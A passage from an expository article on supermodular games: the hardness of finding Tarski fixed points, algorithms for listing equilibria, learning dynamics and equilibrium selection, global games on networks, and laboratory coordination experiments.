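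A lower bound on queries doesn't rule out a fast method, because a method might exploit the formula behind the best responses instead of only querying their values. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, November 2026) proves that no method can find a fixed point in polynomial time if any one of several sets of cryptographic assumptions holds. Polynomial time means a running time of at most a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The result does not apply if the number of coordinates is fixed, since nested binary search then runs in polynomial time.

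One of these sets includes the assumption that repeated squaring has no shortcut. Repeated squaring means squaring a number, keeping the remainder after division by a large number, squaring that remainder, and so on. If nobody knows the factors of the large number, there seems to be no faster way to get the millionth result than to do a million squarings. Other sets involve problems about lattices of points in space, which are different from the ordered sets called lattices in this theory.

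The proof starts with the problem of finding the end of a line of exponentially many steps, where it is easy to take one step and to check how far along the line a point is. An algorithm can guess the halfway point and check it. If the guess is right, the search continues in the second half. If it is wrong, searching the first half finds the true halfway point, which shows whether the guess was too high or too low. This is again one binary search inside another, and Batziou and colleagues encode it in a monotone map by adapting the construction behind the October lower bound.

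Each layer of nesting multiplies the number of coordinates by at least four. To keep that number manageable, the researchers guess several points along the line at once, which requires fewer layers but more levels per coordinate. The AI system ChatGPT 6-Astra found the first version of the argument, which was very complex, and the researchers then simplified it.

### Is there another equilibrium?

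The map built from a logical formula also shows why it is hard to tell whether an equilibrium is unique. Level 0 is always a fixed point, and it is the only one exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. Dang and colleagues use this kind of map to prove that deciding uniqueness is coNP-hard, both for fixed points and for equilibria of supermodular games. A second equilibrium is a short proof that the first is not unique, but there is no known kind of short proof that establishes uniqueness in every game.

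With queries alone, deciding whether the equilibrium is unique takes on the order of k·n queries in the worst case. Running the iteration from both ends and comparing the results achieves this bound. Proving uniqueness from the payoffs is often easier, as in the linear-quadratic game when φλ is below 1.

The worst-case number of queries needed to find a fixed point is exactly the same whether or not we know that there is only one. Chen, Li and Yannakakis cite their earlier proof of this.

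#### Listing every equilibrium

Some games have too many equilibria to list. Suppose a network consists of separate triangles, and each player adopts when both neighbours do. In equilibrium, either all three players in a triangle adopt or none do, regardless of what happens in the other triangles. A network of t triangles therefore has 2ᵗ equilibria, which is 2¹⁰⁰ for 300 players.

When there are fewer, the algorithm in Echenique's *Finding all equilibria in games with strategic complements* (2007) can avoid checking every profile. It starts at the smallest equilibrium. At each profile it reaches, it takes the players who could go higher one at a time, and requires that player to go up by at least one level while nobody else goes below their current action. Bottom-up iteration then finds the smallest equilibrium of this restricted game. If no player would rather go below their limit, the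 result is also an equilibrium of the original game and is added to the list of equilibria. In either case, the algorithm continues upwards from that result.

This procedure finds every equilibrium. If e is an equilibrium above the current profile, at least one player has a higher action in e. When the algorithm forces that player to take a higher action, e is still allowed and remains an equilibrium of the restricted game. The next profile is therefore at or below e, and repeating the argument shows that the algorithm eventually reaches e.

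In the eight-player game, forcing player 1 to adopt leads to {1}, which is not an equilibrium because player 1 would rather stay out. Forcing player 2 as well makes player 3 want to adopt, which leads to the equilibrium {1,2,3}. The algorithm does not need to force players 7 and 8, because they stay out in the largest equilibrium. It then visits 17 of the 256 profiles and finds all four equilibria. According to Dang and colleagues, its running time can be proportional to the number of profiles in the worst case.

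### Choosing a method

For a large network with few levels, top-down iteration is the best choice. A million players with ten levels each can make at most nine million downward moves. The October 2026 bound contains the factor 5ᵏ, which makes it too large to be useful even for 100 players. Li and colleagues also prove that when k exceeds some fixed power of n, such as √n, every method needs at least k times some power of n queries in the worst case.

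Top-down iteration also works with 64-bit actions if each round covers a large part of the remaining distance. In the linear-quadratic pair with φ = 1/4, for example, about 32 rounds are enough. Binary search is better when rounds make little progress, there are only two or three players, and either the equilibrium is unique or any equilibrium will do.

A modeller who wants the largest equilibrium may need a coarser grid if there are many players and levels and the search progresses slowly. If ten firms set prices from 0 to 100 dollars in whole cents, they can make at most 100,000 downward moves in total. For continuous actions, Etessami and colleagues show how fine the grid must be to find a profile where no player can gain more than a chosen amount by deviating. The number of levels is proportional to how steeply payoffs can change and inversely proportional to the chosen amount.

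Such a profile can still be far from any true equilibrium. In the linear-quadratic pair with a = 1, φ = 0.99 and a cap of 200 hours, the only equilibrium is 100 hours each. If players can choose only whole hours, top-down iteration stops at 150 hours and bottom-up at 50. At 150 hours each, a player earns 11,175 and could gain only 0.125 by working half an hour less, which the grid doesn't allow. With steps of a hundredth of an hour, the two runs stop at 100.5 and 99.5 hours.

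## Which equilibrium do players reach by themselves?

Top-down iteration finds the largest equilibrium, but real players may start elsewhere, move in any order, make mistakes, or be unsure of the payoffs. Each of these affects which equilibrium they reach.

### What almost any learning rule guarantees

In plain best response, players expect everyone else to repeat their last action. Milgrom and Roberts find this model unsatisfying because it makes players foolish. For example, two colleagues can alternate between (1,0) and (0,1) forever without noticing that their forecasts are always wrong.

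They therefore study a much wider class of learning rules, which they call adaptive dynamics. Under these rules, players eventually stop taking actions they cannot justify by the others' recent choices. An action is justified if no other action would have earned more against every combination of actions within the range of those choices. For example, if one competitor has recently charged between 2 and 3, and another between 4 and 5, a firm can justify its best response to any belief about prices within those two ranges. The class includes best response, Bayesian learning and fictitious play, in which players respond to how often the others have taken each action.

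Their Theorem 8 states that under any such rule, play in a supermodular game ends up between the smallest and largest equilibria. If there are finitely many actions, play eventually enters this range and stays there. The proof follows the rounds of top-down and bottom-up iteration. After some date, nobody can justify an action outside the bounds from the first round, after a later date the same holds for the second round, and so on. Players who keep experimenting forever can violate the bounds, but only while they experiment.

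If there is only one equilibrium, play converges to it from any starting point. But in the eight-player game, the theorem implies only that players 7 and 8 eventually stop adopting. It doesn't rule out any behavior by players 1 to 6, including switching back and forth forever.

### The starting point and the order of moves

Suppose players 1, 2, 4 and 5 of the eight have adopted. Each of them has only one adopting neighbour and wants to leave, while players 3 and 6 have at least two and want to join. The outcome depends on who moves first:

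| Order of moves | Final adopters |
|---|---|
| 3 and 6 join | {1,2,3,4,5,6} |
| 3 joins, then 5 and 4 leave | {1,2,3} |
| 6 joins, then 1 and 2 leave | {4,5,6} |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 leave | nobody |
| All move at once: {3,6}, then {4}, then nobody | nobody |

If players switch one at a time, each chosen at random from those who want to switch, the chances of ending at each equilibrium are about 40% for nobody, 22% for {1,2,3}, 17% for {4,5,6} and 21% for {1,2,3,4,5,6}. So this group reaches its Pareto-best equilibrium about one time in five.

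#### The range of reachable equilibria

Neary's two-stage procedure also gives the lowest and highest equilibria that players can reach from a given profile by moving one at a time. Players reach the lowest if they first only leave and then only join, and the highest if they do so in the reverse order. Every other reachable equilibrium lies between these two.

To see why, let D be the set of adopters who remain when players may only leave, and U the set of adopters when players may only join. Whatever order the players move in, members of D never want to leave, because enough of their neighbours are also in D, and players outside U never want to join, because too few of their neighbours are in U. Any equilibrium that the players reach therefore contains D and is contained in U. If players start from D and join until nobody else wants to, only members of that equilibrium join, because nobody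 outside it wants to adopt even when all its members have. Similarly, if players start from U and leave until nobody else wants to, no member of the equilibrium leaves.

The range between the lowest and highest reachable equilibria can only shrink as players best-respond, even if several move at once. In the example, the range first runs from nobody to {1,2,3,4,5,6}. If player 3 joins, the lowest reachable equilibrium becomes {1,2,3}, which rules out two of the four equilibria. If player 1 leaves instead, the range stays the same, because player 3 can still join and bring player 1 back. If player 2 then leaves too, the highest reachable equilibrium falls to {4,5,6}. Each time the range shrinks, at least one more player takes the same action at both ends, so it can shrink at most six times here. The range therefore stops changing eventually, even if the players keep switching actions forever.

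Players can't always reach every equilibrium within the range. If players 1, 2 and 5 start as adopters, the range again runs from nobody to {1,2,3,4,5,6}, but the players can't reach {4,5,6}. Player 4 joins only after player 3 adopts, and player 3 joins only if players 1 and 2 are both still adopting. Once players 1, 2 and 3 all adopt, none of them wants to leave, so player 4 can't end up adopting without them.

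*On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices* (Olszewski, 2021) gives bounds for players who all move at once. These bounds also depend on the starting profile, and they cover games with many actions and ties. If players with unique best responses end up in a cycle, the upper bound is the equilibrium they reach by repeatedly best-responding from the join of the profiles in the cycle. The join is at or above every profile in the cycle, and each of those profiles is a best response to the one before, so players can only move up from the join and must eventually stop. Starting from the meet instead gives the lower bound. With infinitely many actions, the construction requires best responses to change continuously.

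In one of Olszewski's examples, two managers choose efforts between 0 and 1, output equals the lower effort, and each unit of effort costs less than 1, so each manager's best response is to copy the other. If they start at 0.3 and 0.6, they swap efforts forever, and the bounds are 0.3 and 0.6. Theorem 8 gives only the bounds 0 and 1, because any effort level is an equilibrium when both managers choose it.

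### Rare mistakes

If players occasionally make mistakes, they can leave any equilibrium, but they may spend much more time at some equilibria than at others. Lawrence Blume analysed a standard model of this, log-linear learning, in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993). At each step, one randomly chosen player reconsiders. In the eight-player game, a player with m adopting neighbours then adopts with probability

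e^(β(m − 1.5)) / (1 + e^(β(m − 1.5))).

The number β measures how accurately players respond to payoffs. At β = 0 they choose either action with equal probability, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing a best response. At β = 5, a player adopts with probability 92% if two neighbours do, 8% if one does, and 0.06% if none do.

#### The potential

The potential of a set of adopters is the number of links between them minus 1.5 per adopter. When a player with m adopting neighbours joins, the potential changes by m − 1.5, which equals that player's gain. Any move that benefits the player who makes it therefore raises the potential.

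In the long run, log-linear learning visits each set S with a probability proportional to e^(β × potential of S). This follows from comparing two sets that differ only in whether one player adopts. When that player reconsiders, the odds of adopting are e^(β × gain), and the gain equals the difference in potential. Under the probabilities above, moves between the two sets are therefore equally frequent in both directions, so the probabilities do not change over time. As β grows, the process spends almost all its time at the set with the highest potential.

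The table gives the potential of the four equilibria at the usual cost of 1.5 and at a cost of 1.1. A player needs two adopting neighbours at either cost, so both costs give the same four equilibria.

| Equilibrium | Links between adopters | Potential at cost 1.5 | Potential at cost 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 3 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| {4,5,6} | 3 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| {1,2,3,4,5,6} | 7 | −2 | 0.4 |

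At a cost of 1.5, the state where nobody adopts has the highest potential. With β = 5, the players spend about 22,000 times as long in that state as at {1,2,3,4,5,6}. At a cost of 1.1, {1,2,3,4,5,6} has the highest potential. The switch happens at a cost of 7/6, or about 1.17, where seven links exactly offset six costs.

The potential differs from the total payoff because it counts each link once, while the total payoff counts it twice, once for each player. If players 1 to 6 join in order at a cost of 1.5, they gain −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which add up to a potential of −2. This sum leaves out what each player gains when later ones join. The word "efficient" in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) is therefore easy to misread. It refers to the equilibrium with the highest potential, which at a cost of 1.5 is the one where nobody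 adopts.

The potential also does not include spillovers onto players who stay out. In the earlier version of the game where each adopting neighbour also lowers a player's payoff by 1, the gains from adopting are unchanged. At a cost of 1.1, log-linear learning therefore still favours {1,2,3,4,5,6}, although seven players would be better off if nobody adopted.

#### Risk dominance

For two players, the highest potential corresponds to risk dominance, an older idea from Harsanyi and Selten. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to take either action. Suppose the two colleagues gain 1 from sharing the program and learning it has a cost c. If the other colleague adopts with probability 1/2, adopting earns 1/2 − c on average, so adoption is risk-dominant if c is below 1/2. At c = 0.6, both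 would earn 0.4 if they adopted together, but staying out is risk-dominant. At the original cost of 0.5, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

The same cutoff of one half applies on any network where players respond to the share of their neighbours who adopt and all need the same share q. Suppose a player with d neighbours, m of whom adopt, gains m − q·d by adopting. Each link between two adopters adds 1 − 2q to the potential, and each link between an adopter and a non-adopter subtracts q. The potential is therefore highest when everyone adopts if q is below 1/2, and when nobody adopts if q is above 1/2. In the absolute game, which equilibrium has the highest potential depends on the network.

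#### How long it takes

When mistakes are rarer, players spend more of the long run at the predicted equilibrium, but they can also take much longer to reach it. At a cost of 1.1 and β = 10, players 1 to 6 all adopt about 98% of the time in the long run. But if nobody has adopted yet, a player who reconsiders adopts only about once in 60,000 turns, or about once in 3.6 billion turns at β = 20.

*Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) finds the same problem on large random networks where players differ in the share of neighbours who must adopt before they do. The equilibrium where everyone adopts is often stochastically stable, meaning that players still spend a positive share of their time there as mistakes become rarer. Yet players who make few mistakes, or who give much weight to past experience, can get stuck in equilibria with little adoption. The number of such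 equilibria grows exponentially with the number of players.

Play never settles permanently. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, points out that in models with persistent mistakes, most players will take the risk-dominated action again and again, though for a smaller share of the time as mistakes become rarer.

He also shows that on some networks, the risk-dominant action can spread without any mistakes. Suppose players stand on a large square grid, each has four neighbours, and a player adopts the action if at least one neighbour has. Two neighbouring adopters never switch back, because each gives the other a reason to stay, and adoption spreads from them to the whole grid. If only one player adopts at first, adoption spreads with probability 4/5. That player and the four neighbours are equally likely to be the first of the five to reconsider.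 Adoption ends only if the lone adopter is first and switches back, because a neighbour who reconsiders first will adopt and form a pair with the original adopter.

#### Other kinds of mistakes and attitudes to risk

How players choose their actions affects which equilibrium rare mistakes favour. In some models where players copy successful players instead of best-responding, rare mistakes favour the Pareto-better equilibrium over the risk-dominant one. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies the effect of attitudes to risk in two-action games where the higher-payoff equilibrium requires the action with the lower worst-case payoff, as adopting is for the two colleagues. In large populations, rare mistakes favour the higher-payoff equilibrium if players' risk tolerance is above a critical level, and the safer equilibrium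 if it is below that level.

Players with different attitudes to risk may not coordinate. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) shows that two groups can end up taking different actions, even though everyone has the same payoffs and agrees on which outcome is best. Under certain conditions, this split is the most likely state in the long run when players make rare mistakes.

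### Small private uncertainty about payoffs

The second way to single out one equilibrium assumes that players choose once and make no mistakes, but are slightly unsure of the payoffs. In a global game, each player sees a private signal equal to the true value of some payoff plus a small error.

Suppose the two colleagues each gain 1 from sharing the program, and each gets a signal of the cost c with a small error. Before seeing their signals, they think a wide range of costs is about equally likely, including some below 0 and some above 1. Suppose both adopt whenever their signal is below a cutoff k. A colleague whose signal is exactly k thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the other adopts with probability 1/2. This colleague then gains 1/2 − k on average from adopting. In equilibrium this gain must be 0, so the cutoff is 1/2.

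Adopting at signals below 1/2 and staying out at signals above it is the only strategy that survives repeated deletion of dominated strategies. A colleague who sees a cost below 0 adopts whatever the other does. Someone who sees a cost of exactly 0 therefore knows that the other adopts with probability at least 1/2, and so also adopts at slightly higher signals. Repeating this argument raises the cutoff to 1/2. Nobody adopts at signals above 1, and the same argument from that end lowers the cutoff to 1/2. Both colleagues therefore adopt if the cost is 0.4 and stay out if it is 0.6, although each game has two equilibria when the cost is known. Vives credits Carlsson and van Damme (1993) with proving that small errors select the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player games with two actions.

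Vives explains this result with the theory of supermodular games. The game with signals is also supermodular if a strategy counts as higher when the player adopts at more signals. It therefore has a largest and a smallest equilibrium, and if these coincide, it has only one equilibrium.

But not every kind of uncertainty leaves only one equilibrium. In Vives's example, each person in a large population who adopts gains the share of people who adopt, minus their own cost. Each person knows only their own cost, and costs are normally distributed and correlated. If the standard deviation is 0.1, there is a single equilibrium when the correlation is above about 0.88 but below 1. Just below 1, a person whose cost is at the cutoff for adopting can barely tell whether the others' costs are higher or lower, so they expect about half to adopt. At correlations below about 0.88, there can be several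 equilibria, because everyone knows the average cost and can use it to predict what the others do. At a correlation of exactly 1, everyone knows everyone's cost, so there are two equilibria for any cost between 0 and 1.

#### Groups that share a cutoff

*Social Connectedness and Local Contagion* (Leister, Zenou and Zhou, 2021) extends this analysis to networks. The payoffs have the same form as in the eight-player game, and each player sees the common cost or benefit with a small error. As the errors shrink, a single equilibrium remains, in which each player adopts whenever the cost is below that player's cutoff. The network divides into groups whose members share a cutoff.

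Their algorithm first finds the group with the most links per member, and this ratio is the group's cutoff. It then finds the additional players who bring in the most new links per new member, counting links to players already chosen, and repeats this until it has included everyone. If several groups tie, it takes the largest. In the eight-player network, players 1 to 6 have seven links, or 7/6 per member. A single triangle has only 1 per member, and the whole network has 9/8. Players 7 and 8 then add two links, or 1 per new member. The cutoffs are therefore 7/6 for players 1 to 6 and 1 for players 7 and 8:

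| Cost | Smallest equilibrium | Equilibrium under small uncertainty | Largest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | nobody | nobody | {1,2,3,4,5,6} |
| 1.1 | nobody | {1,2,3,4,5,6} | {1,2,3,4,5,6} |
| 0.9 | nobody | everyone | everyone |

The number of links per member matters because, when two neighbours are each at their cutoff, the probabilities they assign to each other's adoption add up to 1. Each link inside a group therefore adds 1 to the members' total expected benefit. Every member is indifferent at the cutoff, so this total must equal the cost times the number of members.

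Players with different numbers of neighbours can share a cutoff because they hold different beliefs. At the cutoff of 7/6, player 1 expects player 2 to adopt with probability 1/2 and player 3 with probability 2/3. Player 3 has one more neighbour, but expects players 1 and 2 to adopt with probability only 1/3 each and player 4 with probability 1/2. Both therefore expect 7/6 neighbours to adopt on average. Their beliefs differ because, with small errors, player 3's cutoff is slightly higher than player 1's. This gap shrinks to zero as the errors do.

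Leister and colleagues prove that all players share one cutoff if and only if no group has more links per member than the whole network. This condition holds for every tree, every network where all players have the same number of neighbours, and every connected network of up to four players. If players have the same payoffs and respond to the share of their neighbours who adopt, rather than the number, they share a cutoff on any network. That cutoff is half the benefit of having all neighbours adopt.

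Links to a group with a higher cutoff can matter more than links within one's own group. In one example, three players have two links among themselves and three to the group that adopts first, so their cutoff is 5/3. Three other players have three links among themselves but only one to the group that adopts first, so their cutoff is 4/3. One player in the second trio has more neighbours than one player in the first trio, but adopts only when the cost is lower.

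People therefore adopt in batches as the cost falls. Leister and colleagues find cutoffs of 3, 2.5, 2, 4/3 and 1 in a network of 20 people in rural India, where links show whom each person would ask for advice about a difficult personal decision. A small cut has no effect unless it takes the cost past one of these cutoffs, in which case a whole batch adopts.

A small change in one player's payoff affects only that player's group. If adopting becomes worth 0.06 more to player 1 alone, the cutoff for players 1 to 6 rises by 0.01, while players 7 and 8 keep theirs. In the linear-quadratic game without a binding cap, by contrast, a change for one player affects everyone connected to them.

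At every cost except the cutoffs, the equilibrium under small uncertainty is the one with the highest potential. Log-linear learning with very rare mistakes therefore favours the same equilibrium, although it assumes that players know the payoffs and choose repeatedly. Leister and colleagues also show that the result doesn't depend on the distribution of the errors. But they acknowledge Weinstein and Yildiz's critique that other kinds of small uncertainty, about what players believe about each other's beliefs, can select other equilibria.

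### The case for and against the Pareto-best equilibrium

In the eight-player game, {1,2,3,4,5,6} is the Pareto-best equilibrium when the cost of adopting is between 1 and 2. The theories based on rare mistakes and on small private uncertainty both predict this equilibrium only when the cost is below 7/6. Between 7/6 and 2, both predict that nobody adopts, even though six players would gain by adopting together.

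The main reason to expect the Pareto-best equilibrium at these costs is that players may be able to talk. A promise to adopt is believable in this game. A player who expects the neighbours to adopt also wants to adopt, and one who plans to stay out earns 0 whatever the neighbours do, so neither gains by lying. This argument is weaker if players who stay out also benefit from their neighbours' adoption, because they then have a reason to promise falsely. Talking also helps only if enough players take part. In the first triangle, for example, two players who agree to adopt still need the third to join them.

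History can also lead players to the Pareto-best equilibrium. If everyone already uses the program and players leave only when using it no longer benefits them, the remaining users are {1,2,3,4,5,6}. But if nobody uses the program yet, best responses lead to the smallest equilibrium.

The argument against expecting players to reach the Pareto-best equilibrium is that adopting is risky for someone who cannot count on the others. Adopting costs 1.5, so player 1 gains only if both neighbours adopt, and gains on average only if the expected number of adopting neighbours is above 1.5. If each neighbour adopts with probability 70%, player 1 expects only 1.4 and stays out. Knowing that everyone would be better off adopting together changes this calculation only if it makes player 1 more confident that both neighbours will adopt.

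The prediction of no adoption has weaknesses too. Log-linear learning may take far too long to reach its long-run pattern, and until then the starting point matters more than the potential. The global-games result depends on what players know about each other's information. Neither model lets players discuss the better equilibrium and agree to move to it. Experiments can test whether people take the risk without such an agreement.

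## What do people do in laboratory coordination games?

In a laboratory experiment, researchers pay people according to the payoffs of a game, so they know which equilibria the game has and can watch which one people reach. In the best-known coordination experiments, large groups end up at the smallest equilibrium, but small groups often reach the largest.

### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 people repeatedly choose an effort from 1 to 7. In each round, a player earned 0.60 dollars, plus 0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 0.10 times their own effort:

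| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

A player who raises their effort by one level gains 0.10 if everyone else is already working harder, and loses 0.10 otherwise. This gain never falls when others raise their efforts, so the game is supermodular. It also has positive spillovers, because the lowest effort cannot fall when others work more. Every player affects every other, so the network is complete, though payoffs depend on the lowest effort rather than on a sum over neighbours.

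Every profile in which all players choose the same effort is an equilibrium. The largest equilibrium, in which everyone chooses 7, is Pareto-best. It pays each player 1.30, the most anyone can earn in any profile, so it is also Pareto-optimal.

In the experiment described in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997), players could not talk, and after each round they learned the lowest effort. In the first round, 31% chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. Over the following rounds, usually ten in all, efforts moved towards 1. The equilibrium at 1 is the furthest from the Pareto-best one and pays each player 0.70 instead of 1.30. The same people then played in pairs, with a new partner each round. In these games 37% started at 7, and efforts showed little or no trend.

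#### Why size matters

Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose 7 with probability p and 1 otherwise, independently. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains 0.60 if all the others choose 7 and loses 0.60 if anyone does not. It is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, ran the same game for 30 rounds with groups of 8 and 24, which extends the comparison:

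| Players | p needed to choose 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | Often 7 with a fixed partner, no clear trend with changing partners |
| 8 | 91% | Sometimes 7, but efforts tended to fall |
| 14–16 | 95% | Efforts fell towards 1 |
| 24 | 97% | Never 7, and efforts fell |

The theory of rare mistakes fits these results well. The game has a potential equal to 0.2 times the lowest effort minus 0.1 times the sum of all efforts. If n players all choose effort e, the potential is (0.2 − 0.1·n)·e. With more than two players, the potential is highest when everyone chooses effort 1. With two players, it is the same at every common effort, so the theory does not favour any equilibrium.

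But the theory does not explain how people begin, since hardly anyone started at 1. Crawford explains how choices then change with a learning model in which each player moves part of the way towards the last observed minimum, plus or minus a random amount that differs between players and shrinks with experience. Even if most players repeat the last minimum, the few who go lower set the next one. If each player has a 10% chance of going one level lower, someone does so 79% of the time in a group of 15, but only 19% of the time in a pair. By the time players can predict one another, the group's minimum has already fallen.

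The previous section's main argument for expecting the Pareto-best equilibrium was that players can talk. Riedl and colleagues' review of earlier experiments gives this argument limited support. Communication and leadership helped very small groups coordinate efficiently, but results were mixed in somewhat larger groups.

#### When the median counts

In a 1991 experiment by the same three researchers, payoffs depended on the median effort M in groups of nine. In the main version, a player with effort x earned 0.6 + 0.1·M − 0.05·(M − x)². If players ignore their own effect on the median, their payoffs have increasing differences, because a higher median makes higher effort more attractive.

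Strictly speaking, however, this game is not supermodular, because a player's gain from raising effort can fall when another player raises theirs. If four of the other players choose 3 and four choose 4, a player who moves from 3 to 4 raises the median and gains 0.10. If one of the four others at 3 had already moved to 4, the median would be 4 anyway, and the same move would gain only 0.05. Spillovers are not always positive either, since a player at effort 1 loses when the median rises from 2 to 4. Everyone still prefers a higher common effort to a lower one.

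Crawford reports that every group settled at the median of its first round, which was usually below 7. His model also accounts for this. Unusually high and low choices tend to cancel out in a median, so the median does not drift from its starting point.

A later version changed the starting point by auctioning the right to play. In each round, 18 people bid for nine places. All eight groups bid the price up to a level that players could recover only at effort 7, and they reached 7 within three to five rounds. All six groups that played without the auction had settled lower. The auction selected optimistic players, and each of them could also infer from a high price that the others expected a high effort.

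### A game with one equilibrium

Experiments with the minimum-effort game cannot test the theorem that adaptive players end up between the smallest and largest equilibria, because every strategy profile lies in that range. *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?* (Chen and Gazzale, 2004) instead uses a two-player game with a single equilibrium.

Player 1's production harms player 2. Each player first names a price from 0 to 40, and player 1 then chooses how much to produce. For each unit produced, player 1 pays a tax equal to player 2's price, and player 2 receives compensation equal to player 1's price. Both players also pay a penalty proportional to the square of the difference between their prices. In equilibrium, both name 16 and player 1 produces the efficient amount.

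Chen and Gazzale varied β, the size of player 2's penalty. Player 1's best response is always to match player 2's price. If player 1 names p, player 2's best response is

16 + s·(p − 16), where s = (β − 20)/(β + 40).

The pricing game is supermodular when s is at least 0, which means β is at least 20. It does not have positive spillovers, because a higher price from player 2 raises player 1's tax. It also has no fixed network. Each session had 12 players, six in each role, and the researchers paired them at random in each of 60 rounds.

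The table shows how often players named the equilibrium price, or a price within 1 of it, in the last 20 rounds. Player 1's penalty was the same in all four cases.

| β | s | Player 1: exactly 16 | Player 2: exactly 16 | Player 1: 15–17 | Player 2: 15–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 5.3% | 6.2% | 29.8% | 30.2% |
| 18 | −0.03 | 13.3% | 19.8% | 45.6% | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0 | 24.5% | 27.5% | 47.8% | 57.8% |
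| 40 | 0.25 | 21.7% | 32.1% | 44.2% | 65.0% |

Raising β from 0 to either 18 or 20 significantly increased the share of exact equilibrium prices for both players. Raising it from 18 to 20, or from 20 to 40, made no significant difference at the 5% level.

The formula for s shows why crossing the threshold makes no dramatic difference. At β = 20, player 2 should name 16 whatever player 1 does. At β = 18, player 2's best whole-number price is always 15, 16 or 17, so a confused or inexperienced partner can barely mislead player 2. At β = 0, player 2's best price falls from 24 to 4 as player 1's price rises from 0 to 40. At β = 40, it depends on player 1's price again, but now rises with it, which may be why raising β that far brings no clear further gain.

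With only four or five sessions for each value of β, the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference. Player 1 chose the exact equilibrium price nearly twice as often at β = 20 as at β = 18 (p = 0.064). Player 2 also approached equilibrium more slowly at β = 18 than in the supermodular games, but later caught up.

Convergence was far from complete even where the game was supermodular, perhaps partly because small errors cost almost nothing. At β = 20, a price one unit from equilibrium cost player 1 half a cent and player 2 about 1.4 cents. The 324 players were University of Michigan students, who earned $22.82 on average.

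Chen and Gazzale cite an experiment by Cox and Walker (1998) that shows why a single equilibrium matters. People played in pairs as firms choosing quantities, a game that becomes supermodular if you reverse the order of one firm's actions. They learned to play the equilibrium within a few rounds when there was only one, but did not settle on any when there were three, an unstable one in the middle and two at the edges.

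### Fixed networks

In *Experimental Games on Networks*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) used the same payoffs as the eight-player game, in different units. An inactive player earned 50 points, and an active player earned 33.33 points for each active neighbour, so a player earned more by being active if at least two neighbours were active. This network game is supermodular and has positive spillovers, so its largest equilibrium is Pareto-best.

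The players were students in Innsbruck. They belonged to sets of ten, and in each of 40 rounds the computer divided each set into two networks of five and assigned positions at random. When players knew the network and their position, the results were:

| Network | Active players in the largest equilibrium | Links among them | Potential | Sets that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two triangles sharing a side, plus one outsider | 4 | 5 | −1 | 4 of 4 |
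| Triangle, plus outsiders at two corners | 3 | 3 | −1.5 | 3 of 4 |
| Triangle with a tail of two players | 3 | 3 | −1.5 | 3 of 4 |
| Square, plus one outsider | 4 | 4 | −2 | 2 of 4 |

Most sets reached the Pareto-best equilibrium, although two models predict that nobody is active. The potential here, as in the eight-player game, is the number of links among active players minus 1.5 per active player. It is 0 when nobody is active and negative in each of these largest equilibria, so log-linear learning with rare mistakes predicts that nobody is active in the long run. Small private uncertainty about payoffs leads to the same prediction, because every group in these networks has fewer than 1.5 links per member.

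These results favour Pareto dominance over both theories, at least for small groups over 40 rounds. A player in a triangle needs to expect each of the other two to be active with a probability of only 75%, well below the 95% needed in van Huyck and colleagues' large groups. The potential seems to capture how fragile the good equilibrium is, since the success rate falls as the potential falls down the table. Charness and colleagues attribute the differences to clustering, which is how often a player's neighbours are also each other's neighbours. The two explanations make the same prediction for these four networks.

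Four sets are too few to separate them. Chandrasekhar and Jackson (2025), in *Experimenting with Networks*, point out that people on one network influence each other, so researchers often have to treat the whole network as a single observation. Here the rows are not independent of each other either, because the same four sets played on three of the networks.

Where nobody being active was the only equilibrium, 96% of choices matched it. People were thus not simply attracted to activity.

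#### Uncertainty about the network

In other sessions, players knew only their own number of neighbours and the probability of each possible network. When the triangle with outsiders at two corners had an 80% probability, there was an equilibrium in which everyone with at least two neighbours was active, even though the other two possible networks had no equilibrium in which anyone was active. But in the last ten rounds, only 4% of players with two neighbours and 15% of those with three were active.

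Even at a probability of 95%, activity declined over time, and half the sets ended up near the equilibrium without activity. If everyone had kept to the better equilibrium, a player with three neighbours would have lost money in only about 1% of rounds. Charness and colleagues suspect contagion, where players in an uncertain setting become inactive after seeing some inactivity.

This resembles the prediction that small uncertainty leads people to the safer equilibrium, but the uncertainty here was of a different kind, because players had no private signals about payoffs. It also did not always have this effect. In sessions with the other three networks in the table, most players with at least two neighbours were active. No set collapsed when the network with two triangles had a probability of 80%, though two of four sets seemed to be heading towards collapse when its probability was 20%.

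Groups of 20 could also reach the better equilibrium when each player depended on a few neighbours and not on the least active person in the group. Each group played on one fixed network for 40 rounds, and players took new positions each round. Players knew the network and their own number of neighbours, but not their exact position. On a network with 20 links, activity fell sharply in two of three sessions. On two networks with 27 links, about 90% of players with two neighbours were active, as were nearly all of those with more. Only one of these two networks had triangles, but activity did not differ significantly between them.

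#### The book-buying game

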